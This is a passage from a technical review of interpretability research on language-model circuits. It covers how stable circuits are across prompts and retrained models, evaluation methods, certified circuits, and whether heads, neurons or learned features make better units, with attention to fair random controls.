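In the 1.4B model, circuits from different bands have an overlap of only 0.366, but drawing new prompts from the same band changes the circuit almost as much as switching bands. The low overlap is therefore weak evidence that the bands use different mechanisms. Only about 1% of the band-specific edges appeared in all three draws for their band, compared with 57% to 82% of the core edges.

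The strict core performed poorly in the larger models, but a looser core, made of edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions, recovered at least 99% of the lost accuracy in every model above 70M parameters. The earlier example of ten steps, each with two interchangeable parts, shows how this can happen if every run picks one part per step at random. For each step, the chance that all five runs pick the same part is 1 in 16, so the strict core will contain less than one part on average. But at least three runs must pick the same part, so the looser core contains exactly one part for every step and works perfectly.

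Band-specific edges still helped their own band slightly more, by 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to resample ablation because it disappeared when they ablated with zeros. That test is weak because zero ablation reduced the larger models to near chance. With mean ablation, the advantage was not statistically significant, but transfer in the 1.4B model was only 66%. The evidence against slight specialisation is therefore less conclusive than one might infer from the 97% figure.

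They also tested the full models, without circuits, by replacing the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, at least 94% of the outputs then matched the other prompt's answer, about the same share as when both prompts came from the same band. The replacement worked best in late layers, where the model may already have computed the answer. The result therefore shows that the answer has the same form for rare and common words, but not that the same components computed it.

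Word frequency did affect where the models' predictions settled, which was at 78% to 90% of the model's depth for rare words and at 61% to 72% for common ones. The same mechanism may take more layers to settle on a rare word.

A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar transfer results, with 94% to 99% of the gain carrying over between bands. Its rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, so the larger size seen in the copying experiment is not a general rule.

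### How a loose test inflates scores

Transfer tests need to keep only the edges in the circuit, which Makou and colleagues call edge-level evaluation. The looser test, which they call source-level evaluation, keeps every outgoing edge of the circuit's components.

The difference was largest for the strict core in the 1.4B model. The core's accuracy was 12% with only its own edges and about 97% with all outgoing edges from the same components. In the 70M model, accuracy was 22 percentage points higher when all outgoing edges were included.

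These figures show that source-level evaluation can make an incomplete circuit look almost complete. They are for the strict core, which is missing many edges that the task needs, so the 85-point inflation does not necessarily apply to every published circuit. Source-level evaluation is reasonable for claims about which components matter, but not for claims about particular connections.

### Checking that the tests can detect two mechanisms

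Good transfer between frequency bands would mean little if the same tests always showed good transfer, so Makou and colleagues built a task with two mechanisms. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated which of two rules the model had to follow. One rule was to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what came next. The other was to ignore the prompt and answer from a table the model had memorised during training.

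They trained ten small transformers on this task, and seven learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. This double dissociation confirmed, before the researchers searched for any circuits, that the two rules relied on different components.

They then applied the same discovery procedure and tests to these six models:

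| Comparison | Overlap | Transfer result |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule, different draws | 0.789 | Accuracy almost unchanged (ratio of 0.999) |
| Different rules | 0.211 | Edges specific to one rule did not help the other (−6%) |

Two random circuits of the same sizes would have an overlap of about 0.141, so the circuits for the two rules had little in common. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when the separation is this clear. Mechanisms in a pretrained model might share most of their components, which would make them harder to tell apart. ACDC also keeps or removes an edge at every token position at once, so the tests could miss mechanisms that use the same edges at different positions.

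These results suggest that a researcher can interpret a structural difference by comparing the overlap between conditions with the overlap between repeated runs of one condition, then testing each circuit on the other condition. The agreement templates that Wu and colleagues studied look more like the two rules than the frequency bands, because circuits overlapped well within a group and hardly at all between groups. But Rai and colleagues' circuits for symbolic and verbal sums showed that low overlap doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, so a transfer test between the two groups of templates would help settle the question.

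### Keeping the parts that recur

Some researchers respond to unstable circuits by running the search many times, counting how often it selects each edge or component, and keeping those that recur. Consensus clustering similarly keeps communities that recur across runs.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, add a mathematical guarantee to this approach. Their procedure can use any discovery algorithm:

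1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with a fixed probability, such as 60%.
2. Run the discovery algorithm on the remaining examples.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears.
4. Include a component if it appears more than, say, 95% of the time, and exclude it if it is absent more than 95% of the time. In between, make no decision and leave it out of the circuit.

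The calculation allows for the error in estimating these frequencies from 1,000 runs, and the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

To see where the guarantee comes from, suppose that someone edits *r* examples in the dataset. If the random deletion has probability *p*, it removes all the edited examples with probability $p^r$. In that case, the algorithm sees the same data as before. The edits can therefore change a component's selection rate by at most $1 - p^r$. If the rate was above a threshold τ, it will stay above one half as long as

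$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad r \leq \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p}$$

Anani and colleagues use *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95 by default in their experiments on image models. The limit is then 1.17, so the guarantee covers one added, deleted or replaced example. They report that larger datasets allow higher deletion rates and guarantees that cover up to 59 edits.

According to Anani and colleagues' theorem, a component's status stays the same after such edits, but the formula guarantees only that the majority decision stays the same for included and excluded components. Suppose the algorithm selects a component 95.1% of the time, and someone adds an example to the dataset. The algorithm always rejects the component when that example is present. The example survives deletion 40% of the time, so the selection rate falls to about 57%. Most runs still select the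 component, but the rate is below the 95% threshold, so a new certification would leave the component undecided. The guarantee does not cover new wordings of every prompt, a different corruption or different settings, and it doesn't establish that the component belongs to the mechanism.

In GPT-2 small, certification produced smaller circuits without reducing accuracy. The IOI circuit contained 12.9% of the model's edges instead of 30%, and the circuit for predicting a later year contained 1% instead of 4%. On a harder version of IOI with prompts unlike those used for discovery, certification raised accuracy from 85% to 91%.

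The gains on images look larger but are harder to interpret. On a set of unusual photographs, the full model recognised 7% of the objects and the certified circuits 94%. But the researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class. A crocodile circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would get a perfect score, so high accuracy on this test doesn't show that the circuit explains the full model.

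*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) varies the settings instead of the data. It starts with one attribution graph, which estimates how learned features inside the model influence each other on a single prompt. It then prunes this graph under several combinations of node and edge thresholds. Edges that survive every combination form the core. Other edges that survive at least half count as possible alternatives, and the rest count as noise.

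If each combination of thresholds is stricter than the last, the core will always equal the strictest result, and the extra runs will add nothing. Parekh therefore combines strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds and vice versa. With nine combinations, the pruned graphs had an average overlap of only 0.33 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.35 in Llama 3.2 1B. The set of all edges that survived pruning at least once was about 40 times as large as the core.

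Parekh also tested the core by patching in its features from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output towards the other answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for random features and 1.6 for features with similar influence scores. Patching every feature that survived any combination moved it by 34.2. The core therefore affects the answer much more than other features with similar influence scores, but leaves out much of the total effect. CIRCUS has no formal guarantee, and Parekh tested it only on short factual prompts.

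Keeping only what recurs can work less well for circuits than it did for the ring of cliques, where consensus recovered the separate cliques. If two parts are interchangeable, some runs may keep one and some the other, and a strict consensus will then remove both. Certified Circuits would leave both undecided, and CIRCUS would exclude both from its core. The loss can be large, as in the 1.4B model, where Makou and colleagues' strict core recovered only 14% of the circuit's accuracy. They recommend keeping edges that appear in most runs.

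*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) applies a similar rule to models of protein sequences, keeping only parts that appear in at least four of five circuits. In one model, 149 of 180 attention heads met this threshold, but only 3,394 of 9,461 neurons did.

### Why a stable circuit can still be wrong

Repeating a search reveals only the errors that change between runs. If ACDC always tests *a* before *b* in the earlier example of two interchangeable parts, it will delete *a* and keep *b* on every sample of prompts. Certified Circuits would then include *b* and exclude *a* with unanimous agreement across the samples. Since *a* does the same job as *b*, that agreement would reflect only the order of testing.

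EAP makes a different mistake just as consistently, because it gives both parts a score of zero. If other edges were available to fill the circuit, EAP would reject both parts every time, and certification would confirm that they don't belong. An algorithm that ignored the data and always returned the same 100 edges would score highest on a stability test.

Real searches also keep many choices fixed. Certified Circuits uses the same discovery algorithm in every run, and usually the same corruption and metric. CIRCUS uses the same attribution graph in every run, so a false connection with a high score in that graph would pass every threshold.

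Instability also doesn't prove that a circuit is wrong. The copying circuits in the 1.4B model shared few edges, but each worked about equally well on new prompts from its band.

### Attention heads in retrained models

All these comparisons look for circuits within one trained model. A circuit that is stable there might still not appear in another model with the same design and training data, because training starts from random weights. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained models of 26 designs, with 2 to 12 layers, making 50 copies of most designs and five copies of those the size of GPT-2 small.

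The researchers matched heads across copies by their attention patterns, because head 3 in one copy may do the same job as head 7 in another. They recorded which tokens each head attended to on 100 prompts, then matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of each of the other copies. They measured similarity with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns. A head's stability is its average similarity to these best matches.

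In a model with eight layers, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were generally the least stable in the deeper models, and stability fell as prompts got longer. A score of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the heads recur, because even unrelated heads have some similarity: attention weights are never negative, and the first token can attend only to itself. Heads in the early and late layers also resembled other heads in their own layer, which makes good matches easier to find.

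In the deeper models, heads were more stable when training used AdamW rather than the older Adam algorithm. AdamW is a common training algorithm that handles weight decay separately from its other updates. The models predicted text about equally well with either algorithm, so two models with similar performance can differ in how reproducible their heads are.

In later layers, ablating an unstable head tended to harm the model's predictions more than ablating a stable one, although the correlations were small and noisy. The residual stream, to which all the heads write, was more similar across copies than the heads were. Bali and colleagues used different similarity measures for the residual stream and the heads, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the result suggests that different heads can produce similar overall representations.

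The comparison used attention patterns and did not include a search for circuits, so two copies could still use the same algorithm with heads that look different. But a researcher who finds an important head in the middle of one model should not assume that a retrained copy has a matching head.

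## Heads, neurons or features: how the choice of unit changes the circuit

Bali and colleagues compared attention heads across retrained models. If they had compared neurons instead, they might have reached a different answer. Researchers choose the unit before any circuit search begins, and the search can't divide the model into anything smaller. If a whole MLP block is one node, the search has to keep or discard all of its neurons together.

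In an invented example, an MLP block has 20 neurons. Ten each respond to one sum, such as 2 + 3, and output its answer. The other ten each respond to one country and output its capital. If the whole block is one node, it appears in the circuit for every sum and every capital, and removing it ruins both tasks. If each neuron is a node, each sum has a one-neuron circuit that shares no neurons with the others, but removing all ten sum neurons leaves the capitals intact.

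One choice of node gives circuits that are consistent but not specific, and the other gives the reverse, even though the model is the same. The ten sum neurons together would be a module, but neither search returns them as a group. Shilov and colleagues' community detection would miss the group too, because it links neurons that matter on the same prompts.

### Superposition and learned features

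Neurons may also be poor units because some are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". A layer with 2,000 dimensions has room for only 2,000 directions at right angles to each other. If it represents 10,000 features, some of their directions must overlap, and reading one feature picks up traces of others.

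Two features can share a single number if one pushes it up and the other pushes it down. A unit that responds only to positive values then detects the first feature, and a unit that responds only to negative values detects the second. Mistakes occur only when both features are present, which seldom happens if the features are rare.

A network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. This happens when its features have separate directions that don't line up with the neurons, as in the recurrent networks that Saha and colleagues rotated.

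Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to recover a model's features. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite the model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and researchers usually treat latents as features. Transcoders work similarly but approximate an MLP block's computation. Researchers can use latents from either tool as the nodes of a circuit.

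### Consistency and specificity in five models

Li and Subramani compared these units in two Gemma 2 models, two Llama 3.2 models and Qwen3 4B. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage (CopyColors), and two sets of science exam questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge). They scored the nodes with EAP-IG and RelP, which changes the rules for passing gradients back through the model.

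Each example's circuit, $C_i$, was its top 10% of nodes, and the task's circuit *S* was every node found in at least half of the *n* = 1,000 example circuits. In symbols, their measures of consistency (called reuse), necessity and specificity are:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|} \qquad\qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{random set removed}) - \text{acc}(S \text{ removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact model})}$$

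$$\text{specificity gap for task } A = \Delta_A(S_A) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A(S_B)$$

Here acc is accuracy on the task, and $\Delta_A(S)$ is how many percentage points of accuracy the model loses on task *A* when *S* is set to zero. If removing the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 60 points, and removing each of the other five circuits lowers it by 58 points on average, the gap is 2 points. The random set comes from outside the circuit and is supposed to match it in the number and type of nodes.

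| Unit | Method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Replacing activations with their averages instead of zeros gave the same pattern, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and MLP blocks, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons. RelP's 5.4-point gap comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of about 13 points. In the other three models, the gap was between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

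Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks lack task specificity partly because EAP-IG strongly favours MLP blocks, which are large and few. In the Gemma models, 10% of the nodes is 24 components, and nearly all of those selected were MLP blocks, of which the model has 26. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from the same 26 must overlap by at least 0.85, so circuits for different tasks could not differ much, and the Boolean logic and IOI circuits were identical.

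Removing most of a model's MLP blocks is also likely to ruin any task, so the random sets can't have been a fair comparison when the circuit contained most of those blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition contained all 28 MLP blocks, leaving none for the random set. The circuit's high necessity may partly reflect how much MLP blocks matter to every task. But crowding isn't the whole explanation, because the gap was still between −0.6 and 2.7 points in the Llama and Qwen models, where two tasks' EAP-IG circuits shared only 45% to 49% of their combined components.

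High reuse is weaker evidence of a mechanism than it seems. Li and Subramani also used public checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2-1B to follow it through training. Reuse peaked in the first 32 billion tokens, when 44% to 67% of a typical example's circuit recurred in at least 95% of examples. But accuracy on addition, CopyColors and the science questions stayed near chance for most of training, so the same components can recur across examples of a task that the model can't do.

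A small set of neurons recurs across the circuits for a task's examples, and removing it harms that task much more than removing another task's set does. The rest of each example's circuit varies, but this low reuse doesn't mean that the neurons were selected at random. If each circuit were a random 10% of the neurons, practically no neuron would appear in half of them.

Addition is an exception among the circuits of heads and MLP blocks. Li and Subramani split each pair of task circuits into shared and exclusive parts, this time counting only components that appeared in every example. Removing the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition, and removing the exclusive parts generally harmed other tasks about as much as their own. But removing the parts exclusive to addition reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. This suggests that addition relies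 on some components of its own, although it may also be easier to disrupt than a multiple-choice question.

### Two methods disagree more than two tasks

EAP-IG and RelP often selected different components for the same task. Their circuits overlapped by only 0.23 on average, which would mean sharing about 37% of their components if the circuits were of equal size. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, equivalent to sharing about 72% under the same assumption. RelP's circuits for different tasks overlapped by about 0.38. With either method, then, changing the task altered the circuit less than changing the method did.

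For IOI in Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG's circuit is 95% MLP blocks and 5% heads, while RelP's is 19% MLP blocks and 81% heads. A researcher with only one of these circuits might conclude that the model does IOI with its MLP blocks or with attention, depending on the method used.

RelP and EAP-IG measure slightly different things. In these experiments, RelP takes its gradients on the corrupted prompt, which estimates the effect of restoring a clean activation. EAP-IG averages gradients along the path between the clean and corrupted prompts. As with noising and denoising, both scores could be accurate and still rank components differently. If they do, neither circuit can be called the circuit for the task without specifying what its score measures.

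The two methods' neuron circuits overlapped by 0.16, but both were specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points. So for a given task, at least two rather different sets of neurons matter much more than the neurons found for other tasks. This resembles the degeneracy that Chen and colleagues found among edges, though the evidence here comes from removing neurons from the full model rather than running a circuit in isolation.

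Methods sometimes agree more closely than this. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits for rating texts with two attribution methods, one of which used backward rules like RelP's. Both methods found the same shared group of components in the middle and later layers, with far more overlap than chance would predict.

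### Circuits made of learned features

If superposition is what makes heads too coarse and neurons too variable, circuits made of features should be both consistent and specific. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B, which has publicly available SAEs. They inserted an SAE after each of the 26 layers and treated its latents as nodes. An SAE never reproduces an activation exactly, so they added the remaining error back and held it fixed while they removed latents. The table gives the results for EAP-IG:

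| Unit | Nodes in the model | Average task circuit | Reuse | Specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 234 | About 23 | 91% to 100% | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 239,616 | 2,242 | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| SAE latents | 425,984 | 226 | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

Feature circuits were as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. Most of the improvement in consistency came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% with neurons to 41% with features.

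The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, but the selection rule accounts for much of the difference. Only latents that differ between the clean and corrupted prompts get a score, and the researchers took the top 10% of those. That is roughly 1,100 to 3,100 latents per example, compared with about 24,000 neurons. The smaller size therefore doesn't contradict *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which found neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAE features.

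These smaller units are specific, except on IOI. Removing the IOI neuron circuit left accuracy on IOI unchanged in all five models. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the 256 latents that recurred across IOI examples also left accuracy at 100%. But removing each example's own top latents lowered the log probability of the right name by at least 12, making it more than 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring latents represent the prompt's template, while the latents that select the name vary by example.

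That seems plausible, because a latent for "Mary" can't help when the answer is "Frodo". But each example's own set was several times larger than the recurring set, so some of the extra damage may come from the difference in size. The fixed error also complicates the result, because the SAE failed to explain 53% of the variation in activations at layer 22, and the model still had access to whatever information was in that part.

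Features also have a disadvantage, because unlike heads and neurons, they are the output of another method with its own settings. A larger dictionary tends to split one latent into several narrower ones, which could lower reuse. To check this, Li and Subramani repeated the test with dictionaries of about 65,000 latents per layer instead of 16,000. Reuse stayed the same for IOI and CopyColors and fell slightly for addition. So dictionary size doesn't seem to explain the low consistency, although they checked only the three tasks where reuse was highest.

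The design of the feature dictionary can also change the circuit. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) explains that a researcher can trace a circuit by training a separate transcoder for each layer and chaining them together, or by training a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to all later layers. According to earlier work that the paper cites, the cross-layer version gives sparser and more interpretable circuits. The underlying model is the same in both cases, so a short chain of features may partly result from letting features skip layers.

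High evaluation scores don't establish that the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are the model's own features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. In a circuit made of latents, therefore, the latents may not be real units, and the search may also have chosen the wrong ones.

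### What shared components mean

Before Li and Subramani's experiments, researchers often took shared components as a sign that two tasks use the same algorithm. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the GPT-2 Medium circuits for IOI and Colored Objects. A Colored Objects prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then end with a question about the pencil's colour. The two circuits had 32 distinct heads between them and shared 25 (78%).

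The circuits also work in similar ways. Colored Objects, like IOI, relies on heads that detect a repeated word, but here the second mention of "pencil" tells the copying heads which object's colour to copy, rather than which word to avoid. (Merullo and colleagues blocked the attention that carries this information, and accuracy fell to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give.)

Li and Subramani point out that overlap alone can't distinguish a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. Merullo and colleagues have better evidence. GPT-2 Medium was only 49.6% accurate on Colored Objects, and four heads that help with IOI were not helping here. When the researchers adjusted those heads to act as they do in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and later heads changed as expected from the IOI circuit. They compared only heads and let the MLP blocks respond normally, so the overlap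 doesn't come from the MLP blocks that dominate EAP-IG's circuits. Not all tasks share these heads. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for predicting a later year has almost no heads in common with the IOI circuit.

Components shared across circuits can be real, general-purpose parts of the model. Li and Subramani looked at the 17 components that all six EAP-IG circuits in Llama 3.2 3B shared. Three were attention heads. One sent most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which is common in heads that are contributing nothing. Another attended mainly to the tokens that mattered for the task, such as the digits in addition and the names in IOI, which is useful in many tasks. The other 14 components were MLP blocks, whose roles are still unknown.

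Some components may serve a family of tasks. Feldhus and colleagues had five models rate texts on qualities including grammar, similarity of meaning and sentiment. The circuits for giving a score from 1 to 5 shared a set of heads and MLP blocks with the circuits for answering a yes-or-no question about the same texts. Removing this shared set destroyed the models' ability to judge. In four of the five models, removing it did no more damage to performance on tests of factual knowledge than removing a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks, and often much less.

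In Qwen2.5-7B, the trunk was one head and nine MLP blocks. Without it, accuracy on a fact-checking test was 84.0%, compared with 81.5% for the intact model and 48.0% with random components removed. The comparison with random removal favours the trunk, because the random sets could include early MLP blocks, which are often essential, while the trunk is in the middle and later layers. But removing the trunk reduced accuracy on a set of clinical questions from 78% to 48%. The trunk looks more specific than the six-task circuits, though removing it still affects much else.

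In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) studied more closely related tasks. They trained a model with 58 million parameters on ten ways of editing a string, such as copying, reversing or repeating it. They used individual numbers in the outputs of attention and MLP blocks as nodes, and trained a mask to find a circuit for each operation. Most pairs of circuits overlapped by 0.20 to 0.30, and the circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped by 0.36 to 0.42.

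Some of that overlap would be expected by chance. The largest circuit kept 39% of the nodes, and two random circuits of that size would overlap by about 0.24. Overlap also did not predict function well. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more than most, but did worse than others on each other's tasks.

Mondorf and colleagues got a more interesting result by combining circuits. One operation, "echo", copies a string and then repeats its last item. Neither the circuit for repeating a string nor the one for reversing it could do this, but the two together did it with 78% accuracy. The researchers take this as a sign of some modularity. The result fits the idea of reusable parts, but part of the gain may come from size, because the combined circuit restores more of the original model, which can do all ten operations. Combining circuits also reduced accuracy in one case,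 from 96% to 45% on reversing strings, when the reversing circuit was merged with the swapping circuit.

The contrast between heads and neurons has three possible explanations. Heads and MLP blocks may be so coarse that they hide modules inside them. The shared components may be general-purpose, in which case a model's real parts don't correspond to tasks. Or, as Li and Subramani suggest, a circuit may be a "fuzzy" subgraph that varies between inputs.

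These explanations are compatible, and each has some evidence. The neuron results show task-specific effects inside components that look unspecific. Merullo and colleagues' repair of Colored Objects is good evidence for general machinery, at least among heads. IOI fits the fuzzy description, because the template stays the same while the units that select the name change. The results don't support the assumption that each task has one fixed set of parts that no other task uses.

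### The case for neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that neurons are better units than the field had assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model, even by its most lenient measure.

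Cammarata argues that superposition was a misreading of the early evidence. He attributes many of a neuron's apparently unrelated responses to "recursive generalization", in which the neuron's job expands to neighbouring cases during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The 90% figure is a preliminary estimate, and Cammarata says it depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation one considers.

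*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in its experts' neurons raised prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one dominant role, although some were truly polysemantic.

A small share of a large model's neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron is easy to understand, a complete account of one prediction could be too long to read.

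In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons write as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts usually depended on many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In *Part 2*, they report that selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do.

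If these researchers are right, Li and Subramani's neuron results reflect something about the models, not just badly chosen units. A neuron with one narrow function should appear in few examples of a broad task. Cammarata, for instance, describes a neuron for the *Titanic*, which could help with a science question about icebergs but would be irrelevant to most others. We would then expect low reuse, as in the example of the ten sum neurons.

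A neuron with a single function can still serve several tasks. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output has a single, readable meaning, but removing the neuron could affect answers about both computer security and the Bible. A module for either subject would have to be a group of neurons, some of which would also belong to other groups.

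## Controls and known answers: testing a circuit against chance

Researchers often show that a group of neurons matters by comparing the effect of removing it with the effect of removing a random group. Yavuz's *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* starts from an example in Cammarata's essay on clean neurons, in which Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Without a particular group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Without 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91.

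The random neurons are a null model. They show how much damage to expect from disabling a group with no special role, but only if they resemble the real group in other respects.

### What a random comparison has to hold fixed

A random control should match the circuit in size, because removing more parts usually does more damage. It should also match the circuit's layers, because early components feed everything after them, and its types of component. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, so six components chosen at random will include 0.46 MLP blocks on average. Removing a circuit of six MLP blocks would probably do more damage than removing six random components, whatever the task. The random parts should also be in use about as often as the real ones, because removing a neuron that is inactive on most prompts changes nothing on those prompts. Shilov and colleagues' shuffled communities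 kept the size, layers and overall frequency of use of the real ones.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) shows how a badly matched comparison can reverse a result. The researchers varied the settings of a circuit analysis within defensible limits and measured how often two analyses led to different claims. The claims differed in 73% of pairs for discovered circuits and 68% for random circuits of the same sizes, so the discovered circuits looked less stable than chance. But a random circuit with more than 1,000 edges touches all 156 of the model's components, and circuits like that can only lead to one claim, which made the random circuits look stable. Once the researchers held circuit size fixed, claims about which band of layers dominated differed in 27% of pairs for discovered circuits and 38% for random ones.

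Comparing a discovered circuit with a single random one is also unfair, because the search chose the discovered circuit from many candidates. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, look for the circuit behind a model's answer to one question. On multiple-choice questions about astronomy, EAP-IG's circuits did no better than random edges until they contained about 100,000 edges, or 26% of all the edges in Llama 3.2 1B. Wu and Barez therefore sample several candidate circuits and keep the best. With this method, 1.3% of the edges recovered about 60% of the model's performance on an average question from the same benchmark. A fair null model for that result would also use the best of several random circuits.

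A circuit can beat even a well-matched random set fairly easily. In Makou and colleagues' study of rare and common words, all six tests against random baselines were statistically significant, compared with only 38 of the 160 tests of what the circuits do. The table lists the common controls, starting with those that rule out the least.

| Control | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
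| Random components, same number | Any set of this size would have the same effect | The circuit may contain more of the layers or types that matter for everything |
| Random components matched for layer, type and use | Any similar set would have the same effect | The circuit may supply a constant signal that every prompt needs |
| The complement, run without the circuit | The rest of the model can do the task alone | The complement may fail because the removal disrupts it |
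| The circuit's own values from other inputs | The circuit supplies only a constant signal | Other tasks may use the same information |
| The whole search, run on a randomised network or randomised data | The search finds a circuit whether or not there is one | The circuit may be one of many |

### Twelve neurons that pass the usual checks

Yavuz shows how much a random control can miss. Yavuz tested Qwen3-0.6B on ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm", and selected 12 MLP neurons, mostly by how much the model's preference for the correct option fell when one of them was set to zero. Setting all 12 to zero reduced the correct option's lead by 27%, compared with about 0% for 12 random neurons from the same layers.

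The group also did well on other checks. The effect of any subset was almost exactly the sum of its members' individual effects (R² = 0.99). The subsets ranked in nearly the same order of importance across different wordings of a question, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons reduced the lead by 24%.

But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the lead changed by 1% or less. The activations were nearly the same for every question, typically differing from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing them had removed a nearly constant signal that the model depends on, and there was no evidence that this signal contained information about Paris.

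The replacement values all came from questions about capitals in the same format. The neurons could therefore still carry information that all these questions share, such as that the answer should be a capital or that the model has to choose between A and B. Testing for this would require values from a different kind of question. The inputs that supply the replacement values have to suit the claim being tested. For example, averaging over prompts where a name comes next cannot reveal how GPT-2 determines that the next word should be a name, because all the prompts have that in common.

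### Testing every subset

Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. Yavuz did this for questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify the main character, Simba, and then the killer, Scar. Yavuz excluded questions that the models could not answer reliably, which left 10 or 11 for each of three models.

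For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The answer counts as flipped if the model then prefers "Simba" to "Scar". In the last two rows of the table, a value of 1 means the right answer has lost its whole lead.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that the 12 neurons flip | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
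| Questions that 12 random neurons flip | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Neurons in the smallest subset that flips the answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions with two disjoint subsets that each flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Median loss of lead, values from the question's own first step | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Median loss of lead, values from a different two-step question | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

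These neurons pass the control that the capital neurons failed, because values from another question do disrupt the answer. The same result shows that about half of the effect is not specific to Simba. The groups were still fairly specific to their own questions. Applying a group to another question, with values from that question's first step, reduced the right answer's lead by only 9% to 18%.

Disjoint subsets of neurons can each flip the answer without being separate mechanisms. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 1. If the lead is 5, any six neurons flip the answer, and so do the other six. If the lead is 7, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must overlap. Disjoint subsets that flip the answer exist only in the first case, even though the neurons work the same way in both and only the model's confidence differs.

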